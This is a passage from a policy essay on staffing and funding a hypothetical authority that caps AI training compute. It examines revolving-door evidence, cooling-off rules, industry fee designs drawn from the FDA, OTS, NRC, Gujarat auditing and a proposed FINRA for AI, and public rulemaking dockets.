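The studies partly disagree because the employers wanted different things. A law firm that files patents wants examiners to grant them, while a firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more work when the SEC is aggressive. Developers would be more like the patent firms, because once the cap constrained all of them, a low efficiency estimate would please every developer that might offer the official a job.

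The researchers also observed different stages of SEC enforcement. deHaan and colleagues could study only the cases the SEC filed. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached that stage.

A later study of the same agency, *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), suggests that he had a point. Most well-paid federal officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after they leave, but SEC staff were exempt until 2013. When the exemption ended, SEC attorneys above the pay threshold became less useful to private employers, and they increased their enforcement activity. The prospect of private jobs had apparently been making them more lenient.

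Both findings about the SEC can be true. A lawyer might avoid starting cases that would upset a future employer and still fight hard in the cases she does bring. Similarly, a specialist at a compute authority might skilfully analyse every experiment she receives but never ask for the ones the developer left out.

Scholars disagree about what some of the older evidence shows. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission for its finding that commissioners who later joined the industry voted more in its favour during their final year. But Kalmenovitz and colleagues list the same study among the evidence against a pro-industry bias. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

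The patent study seems more applicable to a compute authority. Efficiency estimates are technical judgments that outsiders struggle to check, and the companies that benefit from lenient estimates are also the staff's likely future employers. Strict estimates would help staff's careers more if outsiders could later see who had estimated well, but efficiency growth is hard to measure even in retrospect.

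### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials were reportedly concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration. MeriTalk, citing the same newspaper, says the White House acted after realising where he had worked.

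The Commerce Department gave a milder account, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The department said it picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

If the Post's sources are right, the White House may have worried about loyalty at least as much as about capture. A written rule would have settled in advance whether a former employee of a developer could hold the post and what he would have to give up. If a compute authority had no such rule, a president who disliked an official's efficiency estimate could remove her and cite her past employment as the reason.

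Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. He resigned after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), so choosing someone from government did not bring the centre stable leadership either.

### Officials who joined AI companies

People have also moved from government to the developers. Dean Ball, who wrote about private governance of AI in 2025, had been a senior AI adviser at the White House science office. In June 2026 he told Axios that he was joining OpenAI (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, an official from Trump's first White House, to its board. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* connects his appointment with the company's growing presence in Washington.

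In September OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former senior official at the government's AI testing body, as a director. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies recruit officials to influence policy.

The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, has counted more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials at AI companies, and also names three former National Security Council staff whom Anthropic hired. The count includes people at Amazon and Meta, which do much besides AI, and many of these officials would have needed new jobs anyway when the administration changed. The count shows how much AI companies value government experience, but it is not evidence that anyone was lenient in office.

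Most of these hires worked on policy, so companies presumably value them for knowing how government works and whom to call. At the SEC, the signs of leniency appeared where contacts were likely to matter most. A compute authority should therefore worry more about an official who may become a lobbyist than about a specialist who may go back to training models.

### Selling shares and standing aside

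Shares are the easiest of these influences to remove. The authority could require new staff to sell all their shares in developers, chip makers and cloud companies before they start. This would be harder for someone with shares in an unlisted company, who might have to accept a poor price or wait for permission to sell. The authority could let that person do unrelated work until the shares are sold.

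Federal law already covers part of the problem. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, an executive branch employee commits a crime by taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The interests of her spouse, her minor children and any organisation with which she is negotiating for a job count as hers. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that officials must therefore recuse themselves during job negotiations.

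If an estimator holds shares in any developer, selling them is the only practical way to resolve the conflict of interest. Recusal works well when an official handles many separate cases and can pass one to a colleague, but the authority's main task would be to produce one efficiency estimate that affects every developer. Recusal would therefore keep the estimator from the work she was hired to do.

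Recusal makes more sense for inspections of individual developers. Former employees of one developer could inspect the others. The authority would lose some useful knowledge, because a former employee knows which experiments her old company normally runs and would notice if some were missing. She could still tell the inspectors what to ask for and leave the conclusions to them.

The authority could also set an entry cooling-off period, during which a new employee may not work on matters involving her former employer. Past presidents have imposed such periods by executive order on lobbyists who take government jobs, according to MultiState (2024), a compliance firm. After a year, much of a technical specialist's inside knowledge would be out of date, but she would probably still have friends at her former employer.

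### What former officials may not do

The main American rules for people who leave government are in 18 U.S.C. 207. The table lists the four most relevant to a compute authority. The descriptions follow the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* and Kalmenovitz and colleagues. The last column applies each rule to the invented authority.

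| Restriction | What it forbids | Effect at a compute authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, for all former employees | Representing someone before the government on the same particular matter, with identified parties, that the employee worked on | An inspector of developer A could never represent A over that inspection |
| Two years, for former employees | Switching sides on a broader range of issues, including matters under the employee's responsibility | A manager could not represent A over an inspection that her staff carried out |
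| One year, for senior staff | Contacting the former agency on anyone else's behalf to seek official action on any matter | A former senior estimator could not argue for a larger allowance in a meeting or a comment letter |
| Two years, for very senior officials | Lobbying | This might cover the head of the authority, depending on her rank |

A general cap on training runs probably isn't a matter with identified parties, so the lifetime ban wouldn't stop an official who set the cap from later arguing against it on a developer's behalf. A senior official would have to wait a year before doing so, but an official paid below the threshold might not have to wait at all.

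None of these rules forbids taking a job with a developer. Even under the one-year restriction, a former official may give advice behind the scenes. She could leave the authority on Friday, join developer A on Monday and help draft its case for a larger run, as long as a colleague submitted it. A person who breaks the rules faces up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful violation. A court can also impose a civil penalty of up to $50,000 or the amount she received for the forbidden work, whichever is greater.

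The rules also fail to address a danger specific to this authority. Its staff would see the unpublished methods of every developer. Confidentiality law could stop a former employee from taking documents to a new employer, but she would still remember which expensive experiments had failed elsewhere. She could speed up her new employer's progress by helping it avoid them. A one-year ban on working for any frontier developer would reduce this danger, but a ban on lobbying would do almost nothing about it.

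### What cooling-off periods achieve

Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined how officials respond to the one-year restriction, using records on 22 million federal employees between 2004 and 2021. The restriction applies once an official's basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, so officials who want to avoid it have a reason to stay just below that level. They found unusual clusters of salaries below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies respond to the incentive, giving up about $6,400 in pay on average.

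So officials care about the restriction, but many can avoid it. A compute authority could prevent this by applying its own rule to everyone with access to developers' secrets, whatever their salary.

The same researchers built a model to estimate the effects of other rules. Extending the restriction to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of workers by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. These effects are small and depend on the details of the model. Drexel University's LeBow business school, summarizing another draft, gives the increase in leniency from abolishing the restrictions as almost 3%. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that better supervision inside agencies might achieve more.

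Other evidence on such rules is mixed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Law and Long that found only a limited effect on public utility commissioners. Another study they cite found little effect on members of state assemblies, while a third found a significant effect on congressional staff.

A ban on employment would change more careers than a ban on contact does. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes a study of public officials who moved to S&P 500 companies. More than a third started their new jobs within two years, so a two-year ban would have delayed them.

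According to PBS, Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated. Bank supervisors under such a ban could still join the many banks they had not regulated. But a compute authority would regulate every frontier developer, so a lifetime ban would end its staff's careers in frontier AI research outside government, which few good researchers would accept.

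### Temptation, recruitment and pay

A simple calculation shows why cooling-off periods can make recruitment harder. Let W be the extra pay an official would earn over her career by moving to a developer, q her chance of getting such a job if she is strict, and d the amount by which leniency raises that chance. The prospect of moving is worth q × W to a recruit who plans to be strict, and leniency adds d × W.

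Suppose a later job at a laboratory is worth $3.2 million to a recruit, and leniency would raise her chance of getting it from 50% to 60%. The prospect of that job is then worth $1.6 million to her if she is honest, and leniency is worth another $320,000. If a one-year ban on taking the job makes half of her knowledge obsolete and so halves the job's value, these figures fall to $800,000 and $160,000. The ban therefore halves both the incentive to be lenient and one of the main financial reasons to join the regulator.

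This assumes that leniency helps her to get the job. If developers prefer strict officials, as the law firms in deHaan and colleagues' study seem to have done, d is negative and a ban weakens one of her reasons to be strict. The case for a long ban therefore depends on whether developers prefer lenient officials, which the studies leave unsettled. The case for a short ban is stronger because a short ban also protects developers' secrets.

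Higher government pay would reduce the temptation without this drawback, because it narrows the gap W and also makes the job more attractive. The authority could also pay people during their cooling-off period. This would help with recruitment without rewarding leniency, since strict and lenient staff would both receive the money. If ten specialists earning $300,000 each left every year, paying all of them for a year's leave would cost $3 million, far less than the $23 million for one full-scale check of a developer's efficiency claim.

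Developers already do something similar to protect themselves. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that AI companies were trying to keep elite researchers with "sky-high pay and strict noncompetes". A noncompete agreement stops a departing employee from joining a rival for a time, and it is worth enforcing only if her knowledge loses value while she waits.

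A body offering ordinary government pay would struggle to compete. The threshold in the one-year restriction is 86.5% of the salary for officials such as deputy secretaries, which implies that they earned about $199,000 in 2021. The gap between public and private pay matters even in professions with much less extreme salaries. Tabakovic and Wollmann put patent examiners' pay after two years at roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while those who qualify as patent attorneys can start on as much as $160,000. They consider higher private salaries one of the main reasons so many examiners leave.

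### Other places to find staff

The authority could recruit graduates and train them itself, so that they arrived without shares in a developer or former colleagues to please. But most patent examiners come straight from education, and those who left had still favoured their future employers while they were examiners. Keeping such people is also difficult. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of those who began working in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who began two decades later. The best educated left soonest. A compute authority that paid ordinary salaries might train researchers who then left to work for the developers.

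Secondments, in which an expert works for the government for a fixed term, would bring in fresher knowledge. Von Knebel describes schemes in the UK and Singapore, and a Canadian one that aims to bring 50 outside leaders into the public service. He warns that borrowed expertise can make a regulator more dependent if it doesn't build its own knowledge.

A secondee from a developer would have the strongest conflict of interest, because she would already know where she would work next. Section 208 would also keep her out of particular matters that affected her employer's finances, which would probably include the efficiency estimate. The authority would do better to borrow people from universities and national laboratories.

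Academics can return to their universities, so they depend less on developers for their next job. They may still need a developer's computing power for their research, which is one route to academic capture. The authority could reduce that dependence by giving academics time on its own computers. But many academics would lack recent experience of frontier training, and even METR's specialists needed help from Anthropic's staff.

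A sensible arrangement would probably combine these groups. Permanent staff without recent ties to developers would make the efficiency estimate, and people who had just left a developer would tell them which records to request and which explanations to doubt. Everyone would sell their shares in developers, and anyone who had seen developers' secrets would spend a paid year away from frontier companies after leaving the body.

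The permanent staff would have to be good enough to disagree with the newcomers, so they would be expensive. Thirty specialists at an assumed $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, three times CAISSI's budget. To pay such salaries, the authority would need the legislature to exempt it from normal government pay scales.

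## Paying for the authority with industry fees

An exemption from government pay scales helps only if the authority has the money to pay higher salaries. The thirty specialists, the paid leave and four full-scale checks of efficiency claims a year at $23 million each would cost $125 million, not including data centre inspections. Suppose the authority needs $150 million in all. A legislature that would rather not raise this from taxpayers will consider charging developers fees.

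The usual objection to industry fees is that a regulator won't be hard on the companies that fund it. How true this is depends mostly on the fee base, the quantity the law uses to calculate the fee.

### Choosing the fee base

Suppose that developers together pay the authority $1 million for every 10²⁴ FLOP in the cap. With the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, the authority receives $100 million. It then estimates *a*, the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and sets the cap's growth using g = E/a, with a target E of 6. If it estimates that efficiency will triple, the cap doubles and its income rises to $200 million. If it estimates that efficiency will grow sixfold, the cap doesn't change and its income stays at $100 million, half of what the lower estimate would bring.

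Under this fee, the authority's income is inversely proportional to its own estimate of *a*. An estimate of 16 would cut its income to $37.5 million, so it would have to lay off staff just when efficiency was growing fastest. The director who approves the estimate would know this, which could bias the estimate downward even if no developer offered anyone a bribe or a job.

Suppose the law instead sets a levy of 0.1% on the developers' combined turnover of $150 billion. The authority gets $150 million whichever estimate it chooses. A tight cap might eventually reduce the developers' sales, but a 10% fall would cost the authority $15 million, which would create a much weaker temptation to loosen the cap. The legislature could remove even that temptation by fixing the total levy and using turnover only to divide it among developers.

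| Fee base | Income if the cap stays at 10²⁶ FLOP | Income if the cap doubles |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP in the cap | $100 million | $200 million |
| 0.1% of turnover, if a frozen cap costs developers 10% of sales | $135 million | $150 million |
| Fixed total, divided in proportion to turnover | $150 million | $150 million |

There are still good reasons to charge for compute. A charge discourages large runs, and an auction of allowances would let newcomers buy them. But the government can send the money to the treasury, so that the authority's budget doesn't depend on it. Otherwise the authority could also have an incentive to set the cap too tight, because halving the number of allowances in an auction might more than double their price and so raise its revenue. The estimate behind such a cap would be wrong, and developers would have a fair complaint, even if some people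 who fear a catastrophe might not mind.

### Drug fees and deadlines

A fee can also influence a regulator through the conditions attached to it. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees that help cover the cost of reviewing their drugs. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee gives the agency no direct reason to approve it. But in return for the fees, the companies got deadlines for the FDA's reviews.

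The FDA committed to deciding 90% of new drug applications within ten months, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. By 2008, industry fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on these reviews. FDAnews' *PDUFA Deadlines May Undermine Drug Safety, Expert Says* explains that the agency risked losing the fee money if it missed its targets.

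Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain why such a condition can outweigh an agency's concern for its reputation. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the budget cut that follows is certain and quick, but the damage from a poor decision may take years to appear and may never be traceable to it.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of the drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market or the FDA required its most severe warning. The FDA pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings and said that the FDA's own records had missed many others. That July he published corrected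 figures of 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others.

The correction barely changed the gap, but the gap rests on few cases. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a handful would change it noticeably. The drugs approved near a deadline may also have been harder to judge in the first place. Carpenter conceded that nobody could say of any single drug that two more months would have made the difference, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

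The 2012 follow-up again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that these late approvals had more safety problems. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the rush cut short the final discussions, when officials settle a drug's warnings. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study left out obvious alternative explanations and used faulty data. With cleaner data and more controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time pressure and safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in this finding, although that doesn't make it wrong.

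The harm is therefore disputed, but a compute authority has little reason to take the risk. If it had to answer each request for a larger run within 60 days or forfeit the fee, it would have less time than the eleven weeks METR spent studying Anthropic. An authority running out of time could most easily meet the deadline by adopting the developer's own figure.

Developers that ask for a higher cap need to know when they will get an answer. The law could set a deadline for the authority without making its budget depend on meeting it, and could keep the existing cap in force until the authority decides. A developer that withheld records would then delay its own larger training run, so it would have a reason to hand them over promptly.

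### Payers who can leave

American banks have some choice of regulator because they can choose which type of charter to hold. Before the 2008 crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks and funded itself through the assessments it charged them. In March 2007 Countrywide, then one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, gave up its national bank charter and moved to the OTS. The move shifted a large source of fees from Countrywide's previous regulator to the OTS.

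Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and Bank of America bought it in 2008. Washington Mutual, the largest bank under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), failed the same year. It had supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue, according to a later Senate investigation. Congress abolished the OTS in its 2010 banking reforms.

The Countrywide case shows that a large company could choose its regulator and that the chosen regulator's budget benefited, which gives a regulator a reason to be lenient even if nobody mentions money. Supervision by the Office of Thrift Supervision can't explain most of Countrywide's worst loans, because the company made them before it changed regulators. The case also doesn't separate the effect of the fees from that of the officials' beliefs, since many officials sincerely favoured light regulation.

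A compute authority would lose more of its income when one company left, because so few companies would fund it. If the largest developer paid 40% of a $150 million budget, its departure would cost the authority $60 million, twice the salary bill for the thirty specialists. The developer might leave by moving its training abroad or, if the law approved several competing regulators, by switching to another. Leaving would be harder if the levy applied to every company that sells frontier models in the country, wherever it trains them, because the developer could then avoid paying only by giving up its customers there.

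### Nuclear licensees who pay almost everything

Power companies can't move their reactors to another regulator. They and other licensees pay for nearly all of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) budget, except for activities that Congress excludes. The NRC bills them by the hour for specific work, such as reviewing a licence application, and recovers most of the rest through annual fees.

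Even so, the NRC can't raise its own budget by licensing more reactors. Congress decides each year what it may spend, and the fees go to the treasury to offset that sum. When a reactor closes, the remaining ones share the cost. The hourly charges, however, give the NRC little financial reason to hurry.

A sound fee base did not stop the NRC from being lenient. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so inspectors could look for cracks. The commission let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses, though the commission's chairman disputed this.

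The NRC's income did not depend on whether Davis-Besse ran for those extra weeks. If the inspector general was right, the agency's officials were considering the company's finances. A compute authority could make the same mistake, even with a neutral levy, if its staff sympathised with a developer whose chips would otherwise stand idle.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

These cases differ in many ways besides payment, so its effect is hard to isolate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that comes much closer to isolating it, in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that are likely to pollute heavily have to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

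The state's high court had added several safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose certification over an inaccurate report. Yet before the experiment the regulator, the auditors and the factories all said the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 for an audit on average, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

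The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and leave a small profit;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
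- in the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

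The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the reduction did not occur simply because better auditors chose to join the new system.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at plants in the comparison group. The cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

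All the changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others to work. Without random assignment, an auditor still gains from a reputation for leniency, and without repeat readings, a factory can pay the auditor on the side. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that it mattered separately, but every auditor in the new system received it at the same time.

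An authority could copy the design by assigning evaluators to developers, paying them from a common pool and repeating some of their work. If evaluators produced ten efficiency estimates a year and the authority checked 20% of them at full scale, the two checks would cost about $46 million. The checks would also be less conclusive than a second pollution reading unless the law specified which tests, checkpoints and scoring rules to use.

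Random assignment would also be weaker with a handful of developers and a few qualified evaluators than with hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. If only three organisations can do the work and one has close ties to the developer, only two are left to draw from. The Gujarat regulator also had real power over the factories. In the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of roughly a tenth of them, so an honest report could have serious consequences for a polluter.

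### A FINRA for AI

The most prominent fee-funded proposal of 2026 came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, proposes an American standards body for frontier models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision and is funded by the brokers. Industry would probably provide most of the new body's funding too, because it would have to attract top researchers and pay for large-scale testing.

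Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would consult developers on its first tests and later write its own secret ones. If the situation became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among developers, a role close to that of a compute growth authority.

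Hassabis wants a majority of the board to be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In his essay, he says only that the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

The essay doesn't specify what the fees would be based on, and that choice would matter most in a slowdown. If developers paid $5 million per model review and submitted 30 models a year, the fees would raise $150 million annually. A slowdown that halved the number of new models would reduce that by $75 million, so even an independent board would have to accept a large budget cut to vote for one. If the fees were instead set to raise a fixed total, a slowdown would not reduce the body's budget.

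The proposal was popular with technology executives. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports endorsements from the heads of Microsoft, Block and Box, and says that even David Sacks, who made the cartel charge two months later, thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal.

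Critics point to FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought should have had the label.

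SLCG advises law firms that work on securities litigation, so it isn't neutral. None of this evidence compares FINRA with a similar tax-funded regulator, and the leniency could have other causes. Bennett's complaint is still relevant to a compute authority, because a fine that companies treat as a running cost can't deter an oversized training run, whoever funds the regulator.

Other critics are more concerned about the voluntary start. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued that a standard without compulsion is only a suggestion, according to TechCentral. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants independent audits and a clear timetable for making it mandatory. A voluntary fee is even weaker than voluntary testing, because a developer that dislikes a finding could stop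 paying as well as stop cooperating.

Dario Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator, with the power to block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). That legal power would stop a developer from opting out, but it wouldn't settle who pays, because a government agency can depend on fees as heavily as a private body does.

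The most detailed advice on funding comes from *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. They would split the work into three parts and finance them separately. Only money from outside the industry would fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Developers could pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations.

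A compute authority's standards would include how it defines efficiency and which tests it uses. Those choices could move the estimate from 3 to 16 without anyone lying, so standards work is where it makes most sense to avoid using developers' money. Developers could more safely pay for the chips used in test runs, provided that they can't decide when the authority may use them.

Nguyen and colleagues would also tie developers' funding to access. In a single agreement, a company would commit money for several years and open its models, including unreleased ones, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. They are less confident about boards. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but members who start out independent can acquire conflicts of interest. On a board of thirteen with seven independent members, one such change would give the industry's side a majority.

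### Who picks the auditor in state laws

The states have approached the problem through audits. The Illinois law, SB 315, lets developers commission their own. Essentially the same system failed in Gujarat, even though a court had already added auditor rotation and the threat of losing certification.

Research on credit ratings suggests that the danger grows with the business at stake. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business to lose. An AI auditor with only five possible clients would have a lot to lose by offending one of them.

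Two California bills from 2025 proposed other approaches. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Developers could still have chosen among the approved bodies. If several bodies competed for the same few clients, each would have had a reason to be slightly more lenient than the others, as the OTS had with banks.

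AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. This would have helped to expose an auditor that lied, but the company under audit would still have chosen and paid its auditor. A cautious auditor can please a client without lying, for instance by asking only for the records that the client offers.

Any of these laws could adopt the Gujarat design with a fairly small change. Developers would pay the same money into a state fund, and an official would assign and pay the auditors. Developers' costs need not rise much, but developers would lose the power to dismiss an auditor who found a problem.

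### Yearly budgets, levies and reserves

For drug reviews, Carpenter suggested relying less on deadlines and hiring many more full-time staff. That would take public money. But if a legislature votes on the authority's budget every year, developers can lobby for a cut without having to show that an efficiency estimate was wrong, and a president who wants a looser cap can ask for the same cut. A legislature may also provide little money even when the subject is prominent, as with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which gets $10 million a year.

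A budget cut could also make the authority rely on developers' figures again, even though it had never taken money from them. If its budget fell from $150 million to $75 million, it would probably keep its staff and inspectors and give up most of the full-scale checks.

Congress has sometimes protected a regulator's funding from the yearly budget vote. It gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a standing claim on money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit that it cut by nearly half in 2025. Legislators can therefore still weaken a body with protected funding, but they have to pass a law, whereas an agency with a yearly budget can lose money if they fail to agree on one.

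A levy fixed for several years offers similar protection, but its renewal can lead to bargaining. The law authorizing the FDA's drug fees needed renewal in 1997, 2002 and 2007, and the agency's deadlines came from agreements with the industry. If a compute levy expired every five years, developers could offer to support its renewal in exchange for quicker decisions or a narrower definition of efficiency. If it had no expiry date, developers could end it only by persuading the legislature to repeal it. The legislature could still review the amount every five years, with the old amount continuing until it agreed on a new one.

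A reserve would help if a developer refused to pay. Suppose the developer that owes 40% of the budget challenges the levy in court and withholds its $60 million a year. A reserve of $150 million would cover the gap for two and a half years. But building that reserve by adding 20% to the levy would take five years, and developers are most likely to sue at the beginning. Collecting the whole reserve before the authority sets its first cap would be safer. Legislators might also be tempted to spend a large idle fund on something else, so the law would have to forbid that.

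Pooled payment protects an evaluator from the developer it examines, because neither can change what the evaluator earns. It does not protect the authority if the total in the pool rises with the compute cap, because the authority could then increase its income by raising the cap. The authority would therefore need both a pool and a fixed total.

A fixed total may not keep up with the cost of testing. If the largest run doubles to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a full-scale check of the next claim of sixfold growth takes twice as much compute and, at the same chip rents, costs $46 million instead of $23 million. Four checks would then cost $184 million, more than the authority's whole budget. The law could make developers supply the computing time for these checks in addition to the levy. Their contribution would then grow with the cap, but the authority could not use it to pay staff.

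## Public dockets and limits on discretion

With a secure budget, the authority can run its own checks, but outsiders also need to see how it turns the results into a cap. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that an American agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final rule. The proposal, evidence, comments and reasons go into a public file called the docket.

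### One yearly decision, step by step

Suppose the cap stands at 10²⁶ FLOP and the law sets the target E at 6. In March the authority proposes an estimate of *a*, the growth in algorithmic efficiency over the coming year. It estimates sixfold growth, so the allowance would be 6/6 = 1 and the cap would not change. The authority publishes the data and method behind the estimate. American courts have expected this of agencies since the 1970s, because nobody can usefully criticise a number without knowing where it came from.

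People then have 60 days to comment. Developer A submits experiments in which efficiency only tripled. A university group compares released models and estimates a sevenfold increase. One of A's employees reads the docket and notices that A's figure leaves out a method her team adopted in January. If A had given the figure to officials in a private meeting, she would not have known about it.

The authority has to answer the significant points. It might accept that one of its tests exaggerated growth, reject A's experiments because A used weak elicitation, and settle on 5. The allowance would then be 6/5, and the cap would rise to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the final figure were so far from the proposal that nobody could have anticipated it, a court might order another round of comments.

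A developer that dislikes the result can sue. The judge then asks whether the decision was "arbitrary or capricious" rather than estimating efficiency herself. The decision would fail that test if the authority had ignored important evidence or given reasons that don't fit the evidence. In 1983 the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and a forecast of *a* is that kind of prediction. But in 2024 the Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. If the law required the authority to offset "algorithmic efficiency" without defining it, a judge could choose the definition, which would determine whether the figure is nearer 3 or 16. The legislature should define the term or expressly leave the definition to the authority.

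All this takes time. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and six months pass between collecting the data and setting the cap, efficiency will have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in the meantime, and the newest methods would be missing from the record.

### Too much to read

Wendy Wagner argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that this procedure can favour whoever files the most. Agencies have to consider everything they receive, and filings have no length limit. A company that leaves an objection out of its comments may not be able to raise it in court later, so its lawyers include everything. The agency then writes a very long document to defend itself against any lawsuit. Groups with little money can't keep up, so they drop out, and the agency hears mostly from the industry even if nobody lies or offers a bribe.

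Suppose five developers each file 4,000 pages. Reading all of them at 30 pages an hour would take about 670 hours. A nonprofit with two specialists has about 690 working hours in a 60-day comment period, so they would finish reading just as it ended. Language models could do much of the reading, but they also make it easier to write 4,000 pages.

A page limit would help more. The authority could accept 60 pages of argument from each developer, plus experimental data in a standard format, and the law could stop developers from raising anything else in court. Each developer would then have to decide which points were worth making. It could still be selective about its experiments, so the authority would need the right to ask for others.

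Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in 40 federal dockets on AI. They collected 2,664 comments of at least two pages and used language models to extract the sources cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

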